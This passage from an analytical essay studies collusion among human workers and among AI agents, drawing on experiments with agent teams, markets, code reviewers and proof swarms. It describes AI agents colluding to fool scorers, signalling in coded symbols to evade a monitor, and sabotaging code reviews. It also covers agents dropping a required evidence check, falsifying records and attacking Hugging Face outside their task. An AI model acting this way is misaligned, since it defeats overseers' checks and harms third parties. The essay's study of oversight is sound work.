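This is a clever way to use selected data, but it depends on an assumption about how many medium-sized groups there were to begin with. Harrison assumed that group sizes followed a smooth distribution with a single peak. The party investigations also departed from that pattern, but 34 of them had three to five offenders, nearly as many as the 39 with one or two, so the gap in the middle is much less striking. Prosecutors rarely charged the senior officials who had known about a fraud, so the number of defendants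 may be well below the number of people involved.

Studies can avoid relying on complaints by measuring behaviour directly. The Hawthorne researchers made their own counts, and the fruit farm weighed every picker's fruit. The merger study depends on complaints, but it compares similar advisers within the same firm, so unreported misconduct biases the result only if misconduct is easier to hide in some branches than in others. None of these studies compared how often the same workers tell a joint lie when they are linked and when they are isolated.

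### When links expose the people who use them

Links between conspirators can also expose them. Baker and Faulkner (1993), in *The Social Organization of Conspiracy*, reconstructed who had communicated with whom in three price-fixing conspiracies among American makers of heavy electrical equipment. These conspirators needed secrecy as colluding subordinates do, though they were hiding from customers and the law rather than from a shared overseer. Managers who had dealt directly with more of the others were more likely to be found guilty, because each contact was a potential witness.

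Conspirators can protect themselves by limiting who knows whom, but then they find it harder to coordinate. Baker and Faulkner found that the networks they studied were generally built more for secrecy than for efficiency. The exception was the conspiracy over turbines, which were complicated and took more discussion to price. Its members relied more on a central group, even though this put that group at greater risk.

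The Soviet schemes had a similar difficulty. Those in which suppliers and buyers colluded in false reporting involved more than 12 people on average, compared with at most five for other types, and party investigators counted 76 people in one case. They also depended on neighbouring areas behaving honestly. In 1959 and 1960, the province of Riazan tried to meet extremely ambitious promises of meat partly by counting the same deliveries more than once. One province could buy meat from its neighbours and pass it off as its own, but other provinces had made similar promises and were doing the same. The scheme collapsed in a public scandal, and the provincial leader, Aleksei Larionov, shot himself.

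Suppose each person who knows about a fraud has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then 14% with three people, 46% with 12, and 98% with 76. The chances are not really independent, because people who feel loyal to each other or fear each other may all stay silent. Even so, reports from insiders appear to matter a great deal. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 report, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

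An overseer has some control over that 5%. If informers can expect the treatment that Soviet ones got, and the chance falls to 2% as a result, the 12 conspirators' risk of exposure in a year drops from 46% to 22%. Protecting people who report their colleagues may therefore be an easier response to collusion than cutting the links between workers, at least in a large group. Protection helps much less when only two or three close colleagues collude, because so few people might talk.

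## Experiments with AI agents that can communicate

Experiments with AI agents can measure the effect of a link more directly than field studies can, because an experimenter can give the same model the same task twice, once with a channel to a colleague and once without. Researchers have made this comparison for agents in a team, a market and a card game. The studies of agents that review each other's work have no such comparison, because their agents always had some kind of link. In one of those studies, nearly every pair of agents came to approve each other's work without the evidence that the rules required.

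In these experiments, agents without a private channel could still read a public one or see each other's moves. The comparisons therefore measure the effect of adding private messages to what all the agents could already see.

### A private channel within a team

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built teamwork tasks for which they could calculate how well the team should have done. In one, six agents act as software engineers. They discuss a list of jobs, and then each agent picks one or skips. Each agent privately knows how costly each job would be for it. The team's score rises when it finishes more jobs and more urgent ones, and falls when costs are high or two agents pick the same job.

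The researchers can try every combination of picks to find the cooperative optimum, the combination that gives the team its highest score. The team's regret is the gap between that score and the one it gets. If the best picks score 100 and the agents' picks score 88, the regret is 12.

Regret doesn't show who benefited, and a team can do badly through clumsiness rather than collusion. The researchers therefore calculate how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own pick. Suppose Ana and Ben share a private channel, and each could have gained 1 by picking differently, while their four colleagues could have gained 4 each. The pair's "coalition advantage" is 4 − 1 = 3. A positive figure means the linked agents had less left to gain than the others, which suggests they took the better jobs.

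The main experiment tested 19 models. Each model did ten versions of the task twice, once with only a public channel and once with an added private channel between two randomly chosen agents. The instructions were otherwise identical and contained no hint that the pair should collude. An AI judge rated the agents' messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

The private channel changed what the agents wrote but had no detectable effect on what they did. The judge's ratings rose by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval includes zero (−0.52 to 1.19). Eleven of the 19 models showed some gain in advantage, only slightly more than the nine or ten expected by chance if the channel had no effect. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed a significant gain when the researchers ran it on 50 versions of the task, but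 they had picked it because it scored high in the first round.

Even the change in the messages may be mostly harmless. On one of the judge's scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. Nakamura and colleagues' printed example of unprompted collusion is a message in which one agent suggests to another that they avoid duplicates and cover more ground, a plan that would work just as well if the overseer read it.

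When the instructions told the pair to maximize their own combined reward, however, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage, and the judge's rating rose by at least a point for 15. A private channel therefore seems fairly safe between agents with no reason to collude. Similarly, Zhang found that communication made people's reports less honest only when they thought the overseer was unfair.

But agents with a reason to collude don't always manage it. Nakamura and colleagues describe "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude in their messages and then often pick jobs that don't help them. Pairs running on the model Kimi-K2-Instruct gained no significant advantage even when they picked first, so they had apparently overlooked better jobs rather than lost them to other agents. An overseer who judged these pairs by their messages would overestimate the harm.

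Colluders' success also depends on what they control. In a hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved the goals they were given, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed. An overseer with little time for monitoring should probably spend it on the few workers whose decisions affect everyone else.

The researchers also varied the shape of the network. When every agent could talk to every other, teams had lower regret and showed fewer signs of unprompted collusion over the private channel than in sparser networks. In a meeting-scheduling task, some agents spread a false claim that a colleague was away all week. In most networks, when all the liars named the same colleague, belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of liars. The lies damaged the schedule more when each liar named a different colleague, but agents mostly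 disbelieved these claims in networks where no two agents were more than two steps apart, because they could check with their neighbours.

So an overseer who cuts links to stop collusion may also stop honest workers from exposing a lie. Looking for links that only a few workers share makes more sense. In the private-channel experiment, though, Nakamura and colleagues could not separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

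### Sellers who can message each other

Agents' gains from talking are easier to see in a market. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five sellers and five buyers trade metal over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so a price of $90 would split the gain equally. The researchers ran ten sessions in which the sellers, all running on GPT-4.1, could message each other, and ten in which they could not.

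Sellers who could talk coordinated more in their private reasoning, and they asked for higher and increasingly similar prices. It is less clear that this did them any good:

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) |
| Sellers' total profit | $451 (381 to 521) | $613 (385 to 919) |

The 95% intervals in brackets overlap for both measures, so ten sessions are too few to say much about either. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests that the linked sellers made about 43 sales per session, compared with about 80 for the others. The linked sellers had agreed on a price that many buyers refused to pay.

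Pressure on the sellers had a larger effect than the link between them. When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with low margins, the average price rose from $90.52 to $96.26. Without the threat, an AI overseer that read the sellers' messages and could restrict them lowered the average to $86.24. With both the threat and the overseer, the price was $96.16, almost the same as with the threat alone. Some of the increase under the threat may not be collusion, since a threatened seller might refuse to lower its price whatever the others do.

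The overseer punished collusion by limiting messages to five characters. Sellers then sent single symbols such as "~" and "↓", which Agrawal and colleagues think could mean "hold prices" and "lower prices". Messages this short can still carry a signal when sellers only need to agree on which way to move a price.

### When one agent refuses

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, let agents choose whether to form a link. They offered players in four-player games a secret tool, either a private channel or a set of private hints, and described it as unfair to the other players. A player that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted.

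Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of these offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every one. Claude's refusals also blocked pacts that other models had accepted, because those models often chose Claude as their partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but when the tool was the hints, it invited Claude 97% of the time, so only 3% of those pacts took effect. With the private channel, 30% did. DeepSeek-R1 also accepted every offer, but only 5% of its pacts took effect with the hints and 23% with the private channel.

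Drexler argued that collusion is fragile if a single defector can spoil it, and these results support his claim for pacts between two players. But the experiment gave each player only one try at finding a partner. In a real system, an agent that was refused might ask another. The overseer can't rely on a refusal to prevent this unless the refusing agent also reports the invitation.

The refusals also depended on the wording. When the offer described the same private tool without calling it unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints about half the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz varied the wording of the original offer, not of the partner's invitation, so they didn't show that Claude would accept a neutrally worded pact. Still, an agent looking for an accomplice has no reason to say that its plan is unfair.

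Zeng and Rudzicz had four small models play Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, with and without a private channel. In the game, players lay cards face down and say what the cards are, and the next player may challenge the claim. Players with the channel challenged 30.7% of the time, compared with 97.6% without it, and scored 31.8 points per game instead of 10.3. In about 74% of their messages, they agreed not to challenge each other.

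Of the three comparisons with and without a link, this one shows by far the largest effect, and it involves the kind of checking that an overseer relies on. The setup also strongly encouraged the players to accept the tool, since they were competing and the offer presented it as a way to get ahead of the others. In contrast, the agents in Nakamura and colleagues' main experiment had a shared goal and a neutral channel, and did almost nothing with the channel.

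### Agents that review each other's work

Overseers often have AI agents check each other's work to save human effort. *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* (2025) simulated this with agents that had an incentive to get code with a hidden backdoor past a reviewer. Six of the seven models submitted impaired code in 34.9% to 75.9% of attempts, while GPT-5 did so in at most 10%.

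Every agent in the simulation had a link to its reviewers, so these rates measure the models' willingness to sabotage code, not the effect of the link. The saboteurs' choice of reviewers is better evidence of coordination. They asked other saboteurs for a review 29.2% to 38.5% of the time, compared with 20% if they had chosen at random. An overseer can easily remove that advantage by assigning reviewers itself.

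These agents had an incentive to sabotage from the start, but agents can also stop checking each other's work when their only incentive is to judge it correctly. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed to study this. Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, both do a task of their own, such as testing a piece of code, and then judge whether the other's answer is right. An agent must reject the other's work unless it has received the complete log of how the other did it.

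The agents can never send each other the full log. Each can send five messages of 200 characters, or 1,000 characters in all, while the average log is 5,289 characters long, according to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report on the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The rule therefore requires them to reject each other's work. They did so at first, but in 93.6% of runs across ten models, they came to accept it without the log. Rzeczpospolita adds that this became the norm in 79% of runs, and that both agents accepted in 66% of all episodes.

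Stronger models were not more obedient. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues compared, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks but took part in mutual acceptance in 82% of episodes. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest rate, 14%.

### Why blind acceptance pays

The game awards points for a correct verdict, whether or not the agent followed the rule. If the colleague's work is right with probability *p*, accepting it unseen earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*), so accepting earns more whenever *p* is above one half.

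Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo and colleagues studied most closely, gets about 87% of its tasks right. Accepting therefore earns 8.7 points on average, and rejecting earns 1.3. Both agents' verdicts count towards a shared reward, so over ten episodes a pair that always accepts can expect 174 points, while a pair that follows the rule and always rejects can expect 26. After most rejections, an agent that follows the rule also receives feedback that its verdict was wrong.

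An agent gains the same 7.4 points by accepting, regardless of what its colleague does. Neither agent needs the other's cooperation, and a reviewer that never communicated with anyone would have the same incentive. In the earlier audit example, by contrast, lying was worthwhile only if the two workers had a pact or each expected the other to lie.

A natural remedy is to punish an agent for accepting work that turns out to be faulty. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting faulty work costs a further λ. Blind acceptance then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ) on average, and rejection earns 1 − 2*p*. Acceptance still pays unless

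λ ≥ (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

When the colleague is right 87% of the time, the extra penalty has to be about 11 times the reward for a correct verdict. This rises to 36 times at 95% and 196 times at 99%. Better workers make fewer mistakes, so a reviewer who doesn't check their work is less likely to be penalized. A penalty that works now may therefore be too small after the overseer upgrades the workers.

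The agents seem to learn this from experience. After each episode, they write a private note on what went well or badly. In Shi and colleagues' published records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted without a log. Agents that were still rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 63.8% of the time after such a note, and 11.4% after a note that did not loosen the rule.

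The agents' behavior differed by model. According to Rzeczpospolita, agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash openly negotiated a deal in 90% of runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent often tried accepting and earned the reward, and then the other did the same. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 usually stopped following the rule at about the same time without discussing it.

### Memory, rewards and new partners

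Because agents learn to accept over many episodes, limiting what they remember should help. Luo and colleagues report that restricting the agents' history reduced the behaviour in Shi and colleagues' experiments, and Rzeczpospolita reports that erasing their memory eliminated it. But agents that work on long projects need their memory, so the overseer would want to know how much must be removed.

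*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with a shorter version of the game. Once both agents in a pair had accepted without the log in two episodes, Cahyono saved the pair's history, then restarted the pair several times with one thing changed. The table gives the share of the following episodes in which both agents accepted, for 15 pairs per model.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
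|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and a notice says so | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and agents lose their private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops and agents lose their past conversations | 0% | 100% | 45% |
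| Reward stops and agents lose all memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty row is the most surprising. A correct acceptance earns 10 points, so after the penalty an agent could never do better by accepting than by rejecting. Yet the agents mostly kept accepting, at least for the four episodes that Cahyono observed. Pairs that never received rewards never began to accept, so the reward is needed to start the behaviour, though memory can then keep it going.

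Erasing part of the memory is unreliable because what the agents need to forget depends on the model. The percentages may be somewhat high because Cahyono used only pairs that had started accepting within ten episodes.

Replacing one agent, the AI counterpart of staff rotation, had mixed results. With the reward off, the newcomer always rejected, but the agent that stayed still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward on, GPT-6-Luna pairs reached mutual acceptance within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Gemini pairs did so in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both were new. DeepSeek pairs always did, even when both agents were new.

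The most effective change was removing the message limit so that agents could send complete logs. When Cahyono did this and made one agent's work faulty, reviewers that had been accepting work without logs accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. In this game, the overseer's problem arose because the message limit kept agents from sending the evidence the rule required.

A wider channel may not always be enough to get the full log delivered. When Luo and colleagues gave their untrained agents room to send the log, the agents sent a complete, word-for-word copy only half the time. An overseer could avoid this by having the software deliver the log automatically.

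### Training agents to insist on evidence

Luo and colleagues kept the message limit, the memory and the misleading feedback, and trained the agents to withstand them. Their method, PROVE, scores a verdict according to the evidence behind it. If the complete log has arrived, a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores -1. Without the complete log, accepting scores -1 and rejecting scores 0. Rejecting is then better however often the colleague is right, so the overseer doesn't have to keep raising a penalty as the workers improve.

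After training on 192 six-episode games, Qwen3.6-27B was tested on ten-episode games with new tasks. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. When the log did arrive, the agents accepted about 92% of the time, as before, so they had not learned to reject everything. They got 86.5% of their own tasks right, compared with 87.0% before training.

The training has to reward the agents' own work as well as their reviews. Without the reward for their own work, agents solved 80.8% of their tasks after four rounds of training, compared with 86.7% under the full method. The same model serves as both worker and reviewer, so a change meant for one role can harm the other.

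Trained agents still received feedback that their rejections were wrong, and they received more of it than before because they rejected more. Untrained agents responded with a note loosening the rule 78% of the time, compared with 32% for trained agents. After writing such a note, untrained agents then accepted without the log in 72% of cases, compared with 9% for trained agents.

The result is impressive, but it comes from one game with a rule that a computer can check by comparing text. A computer can't check a rule such as "accept only a convincing argument" that way. The overseer also needs a record that workers can't forge. Even when agents obey the rule, their reviews may not be informative. Under the message limit, trained agents rejected 94.5% of their colleagues' work, although 87% of it was right. An overseer who wants to know which work is good still has to get the logs through.

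### Collusion or drift?

Shi, Luo and Cahyono all call this behaviour collusion. Luo and colleagues add that it requires no intent to deceive. Each agent could be drifting from the rule on its own, under feedback that punishes obedience.

Drift explains much of the evidence. Agents keeping a bargain should stop when the other side breaks it. Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with a trained one that almost always rejected. The untrained agent still accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent, a difference well within the margin of error. Cahyono's agents also kept accepting when paired with newcomers that always rejected, though GPT-6-Luna and Gemini did so less often than with their old partners.

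Two untrained agents both accepted in 65.0% of episodes, more than the roughly 53% expected if each accepted 72.5% of the time independently. But this gap could arise without either agent influencing the other, because both become more lenient as the episodes go by.

Another of Shi and colleagues' experiments rewarded agents for accepting work, whether or not it was right. Mutual acceptance by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero, according to Rzeczpospolita. An agent seeking only points should have accepted more often. These agents seem to have broken the rule when they could justify this as judging the work accurately.

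The open deals between Gemini agents, however, look much more like collusion. The agents discussed a rule they both understood, agreed to break it and shared the reward. A Qwen3.8-27B agent also wrote in its reasoning that the condition for accepting was not met but that it would accept anyway to maximize its gain. In either case, the overseer receives an approval that falsely indicates someone has read the log.

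"Drift" probably describes most runs better, while "collusion" fits those with an explicit deal. The distinction affects what the overseer should do, because separating the agents or rewarding informers might break up a deal, but neither would do much to correct an agent that has learned from its own feedback to ignore a rule.

It also affects how much of the 93.6% one can attribute to the link. An experimenter could test this by giving isolated reviewers the same tasks and feedback, along with short summaries of the work, but no way to talk to whoever did it. If these reviewers came to accept work without the log about as often, the link would be adding little. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Cahyono ran this test, but given the incentives, isolated reviewers would probably start accepting work without the log too.

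### Reading the agents' internal states

An overseer who reads the workers' messages will miss agents that coordinate without discussing it. In one environment that Rose and colleagues studied, agents colluded without being told to, and they put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The researchers therefore examined the models' internal activity using probes, small classifiers that learn which patterns of activity go with collusion.

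They trained the probes on committee discussions and tested them on a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and signals to a teammate through ordinary table talk. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random colluding game than to a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game as collusive when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour in the table talk, according to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*

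However, the colluders in these tests had instructions to collude and the honest agents did not. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the same instructions but refused. The published type of probe scored 0.46 and could not tell the refusers from the colluders. Mohsin and Rahman's own best probe scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once they removed the instructions from the model's input, because it had mostly learned to recognize agents that had been asked to collude.

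The decision itself leaves some trace. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on agents that had freely chosen whether to join in, it scored 0.73 without the instructions. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of honest discussions, it caught 45% of attempts to collude. Rose and colleagues' probes also worked only partly on agents that colluded without instructions. Reviewers that learn to skip the log would be hard for such probes to detect, because nobody tells them to collude. For these reviewers, the overseer can use a much simpler check and record whether the log arrived before the approval.

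## Observed behaviour in large groups of AI agents

Most of the experiments with AI agents involved between two and ten agents, and the experimenters decided who could talk to whom. In 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ran a much larger group and saw behaviour that nobody had planned. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone but built a shared message board and used it to cheat. DeepMind gave its agents a shared library, and a method for faking proofs spread through it.

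### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. About 1,200 of them ended up on a message board, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

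*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the board. Agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the board by 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

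The trouble began with some ExploitGym tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible, because the program can't be broken into through the flaw named in the task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one the models had solved.

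On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message, visible to other agents, asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got each flag. Deceiving this scorer became their main joint project, which makes the case an example of horizontal collusion. In fact, OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so any of these agents could have passed by submitting the one it had. OpenAI says the extra work did not improve their scores.

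### Dividing the work

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger compute budget. The founder shared its notes with the newcomer, which began assigning work. Some agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, some tried to alter the records of their own work, and others tried to interfere with the scoring.

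While it was active, the newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, pausing others and vetoing a plan. Galbraith described hierarchies that add lateral links, but these agents started with only lateral links and built a hierarchy from them that did not include the overseer.

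The hierarchy worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky plan, said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, and waited about 40 seconds. Others ignored requests to pause or overwrote each other's work.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same project. On 11 July, an agent found a way to get private data from the company's systems, and others shared it on the board. About 20% of the agents on the board were already involved in the attack, and within hours over 90% were. Most hoped to find out how the scorer worked, but they found nothing that helped them deceive it. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped abruptly early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

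By then the group had not found a general way to deceive the scorer. At least 96 agents had falsified small parts of their own records, but Wijk and colleagues found only tests and no successful deception. The agents' reasoning was nearly always about fooling the scorer and hardly ever about hiding from people.

That last finding is less certain than the others. There was too much text for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it. The model was also one of the two that took part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

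### Agents that risked their own tasks

The agents on the board hardly ever made explicit trades for help. In one of the few that Wijk and colleagues found, an agent offered to run a process for another if that agent would do the same in return. Agents mostly gave away what they knew, and the investigators didn't notice any that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

Much of this sharing is easy to explain without special loyalty. The agents were trying to deceive the same scorer, so one agent's discovery was useful to all of them, and posting it took very little effort. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or returning a favour.

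But some agents took part in experiments that could ruin their runs. The coordinator had recruiters look for agents that had little budget left. Recruiters also approached agents that had already seen their flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. The recruiters could be insistent. One told a reluctant agent that it had no score left to lose and that its result would save hundreds of others. Another agent still had a very large budget but agreed to sacrifice its run after reasoning that its chances were probably near zero.

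By contrast, the agent that first proposed one of these experiments cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its work. It estimated a risk of more than 10% to its task and decided that the group already had enough evidence. Agents seem to have made sacrifices most readily when they thought they had little to lose.

Agents near the end of their runs passed their notes to others and set up experiments whose results they would never see. Even small sacrifices like these are a problem for the theory of repeated dealings, in which workers have no reason to keep a pact on their last job. Tirole's remedy of keeping relationships short would probably not have stopped these agents. They behaved as if they cared how other agents fared after their own runs ended, though they may only have learned to act that way.

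### Refusing without telling anyone

Some agents that found the board did not join in. OpenAI quotes two that recognized the activity as unethical or as hacking and decided to stay out of it. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that considered the attack malicious and so avoided it, and another that kept using stolen login details but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

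In one case an objection changed what the group did. An agent wanted to email the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first dropped the plan. Both agents had scruples about the email but were using systems they had no right to use.

Peers could also override an agent's doubts. In an exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent paused because its task didn't authorize it to interfere with another company's systems. A second agent posted a message that set a six-minute deadline and told the first to go ahead. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued.

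Wijk and colleagues found no agent that told a human what was going on. They found between three and six that considered telling one. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it, though none of them looked for one.

If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 400 chance of reporting, the chance that all of them stayed silent would have been about 5%. But nearly all of them ran on the same model and probably made similar decisions, so their large number protected the overseer much less than the same number of human conspirators would have.

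### One hundred agents and a shared library

Google DeepMind's case has a much better record of dissent. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues describe it in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). They gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The conjectures ranged from easy exercises to open problems and were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

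Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472* that the agents could post on a public bulletin board and send each other private messages. They also had a shared library, to which the system added every proof the grader accepted. They were instructed not to bypass the grader and warned that they would receive zero credit if they did.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent discovered that it could change what the symbols in a theorem meant, which made a hard statement trivially true without changing its text, and the grader accepted this. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

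Of the 100 agents, nine used the trick without hesitation, and five more refused at first but then gave in. Another 24 refused and protested, and the other 62 never noticed it. Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 63% protested.

The library led to both the cheating and much of the protest. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that agents looking there for good techniques found the false proofs instead. Some worked out the trick and saved it in their own notes. Others read the same proofs and realized they contained no mathematics. One of these agents privately warned three colleagues that they had been swindled. Another confirmed the flaw in a test file but refused to use it, then posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit.

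The library also made the threat of zero credit less believable, because agents could see that others had used the trick and kept their credit. One agent that later cheated wrote that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Honest agents were also losing out, because each problem closed as soon as one agent had an accepted proof, and a cheat could get one in a fraction of the time a real proof took. Some of the agents that cheated had first tried to compete honestly.

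### Complaints that nobody read

The protesting agents could not stop the cheating. They complained through a feedback line they believed reached the organizers, but nobody monitored it during the run. They had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalize whoever had submitted it. Most of the other agents were still working on hard proofs, unaware that anything was wrong.

The complaints were often useful. Several agents, including some that were also cheating, suggested specific repairs. According to tbreak, one proposal was for the grader to check that each proof matched the original statement. Paglieri and colleagues blame the failure on the design of the institution rather than on the agents' lack of norms. That seems right about the feedback line, since an organizer who had read the complaints as they came in could have stopped the run.

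The two groups differed in several ways that could explain why agents protested in one and told no human in the other:

| | OpenAI's agents | DeepMind's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Links between agents | Unauthorized and hidden | Allowed and visible |
| Who was on the channel | About 1,200 agents that found it | All 100 from the start |
| What one agent's cheating did to others | Could help them | Took problems away from them |
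| Way to reach a human | None that the agents saw | A feedback line |

DeepMind's honest agents had a selfish reason to object, because every false proof left them with fewer problems to solve. On OpenAI's board, an agent lost nothing when another cheated, and it might learn something from the cheating. Overseers who want workers to inform on each other may therefore do better if cheating by one worker hurts the others. But the agents who objected mostly wrote about integrity rather than lost credit, and the two groups ran on different companies' models.

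### Did the board attract cheats or create them?

The agents on OpenAI's board may have been unusually willing to cheat before they found it. Anderson made this argument in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, before seeing the findings of OpenAI or of Wijk and colleagues. Anderson reasoned that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way around its task, and suggested that this might also explain why there was no sign of agents reporting the others.

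The later findings fit this explanation. Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed were ones no model had solved, and according to OpenAI's technical report, agents with more computation for reasoning were more likely to join the board. Suppose OpenAI ran 20,000 agents, and the 1,200 that would have tried to cheat anyway were the ones that found the board. Every agent on the board would then be a cheat, even though the board had not led any of them to cheat.

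But the board clearly affected what these agents did. The attack on Hugging Face spread to nearly all of them within hours of one agent finding a way in, whereas isolated agents would each have had to find their own. The board also let agents use their peers' behaviour as an excuse. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were also taking part in the attack.

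DeepMind's run avoids this kind of selection because every agent had access to the library from the start. Only 14% of the agents cheated, though the figure might have been higher if the problems had lasted longer and more agents had noticed the trick. The five that first refused and later cheated are the best evidence that seeing others cheat can change an agent's behaviour. But they had also seen their chances of succeeding honestly shrink, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the example and how much from the competition.

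### Training to work with other agents

OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them through an official tool. It believes the unauthorized communication grew out of this training. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying it trained the main model in the incident for persistence and multi-agent collaboration, among other abilities. This training could explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers and treated another agent's permission as if it came from someone in charge.

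OpenAI supports this with an analysis of one training run that contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The training sometimes rewarded the behaviour.

This is suggestive, but over the same period the model also learned to cheat in more elaborate ways and to probe its surroundings more often. Any of these habits could have led it to the board. The model might also have learned about message boards directly, because agents had been using an earlier one since May, while the model was being trained. OpenAI wiped that board in early July without its security leaders understanding what it was, and the agents built the new one within days.

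Two other incidents suggest that this behaviour extends beyond one test or one company. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to outside researchers, OpenAI agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Clark puts the number of posts at 18,000. The agents had a web-search task and were supposed to only read the internet, but they pooled their answers and shared ways around their restrictions.

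The other incident occurred in a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most did not involve coordination, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a Mythos 5 agent that deliberately published its own login details so that agents in other runs could use them, and later left them instructions on how to coordinate.

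Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains agents to work together in much the same way as OpenAI, but this is a guess. If so, the training could be the common cause. If not, agents may be learning to cooperate because it helps them finish tasks, which would be harder to prevent. A developer could test this by training one version of a model with multi-agent training and one without, then giving both the same impossible tasks.

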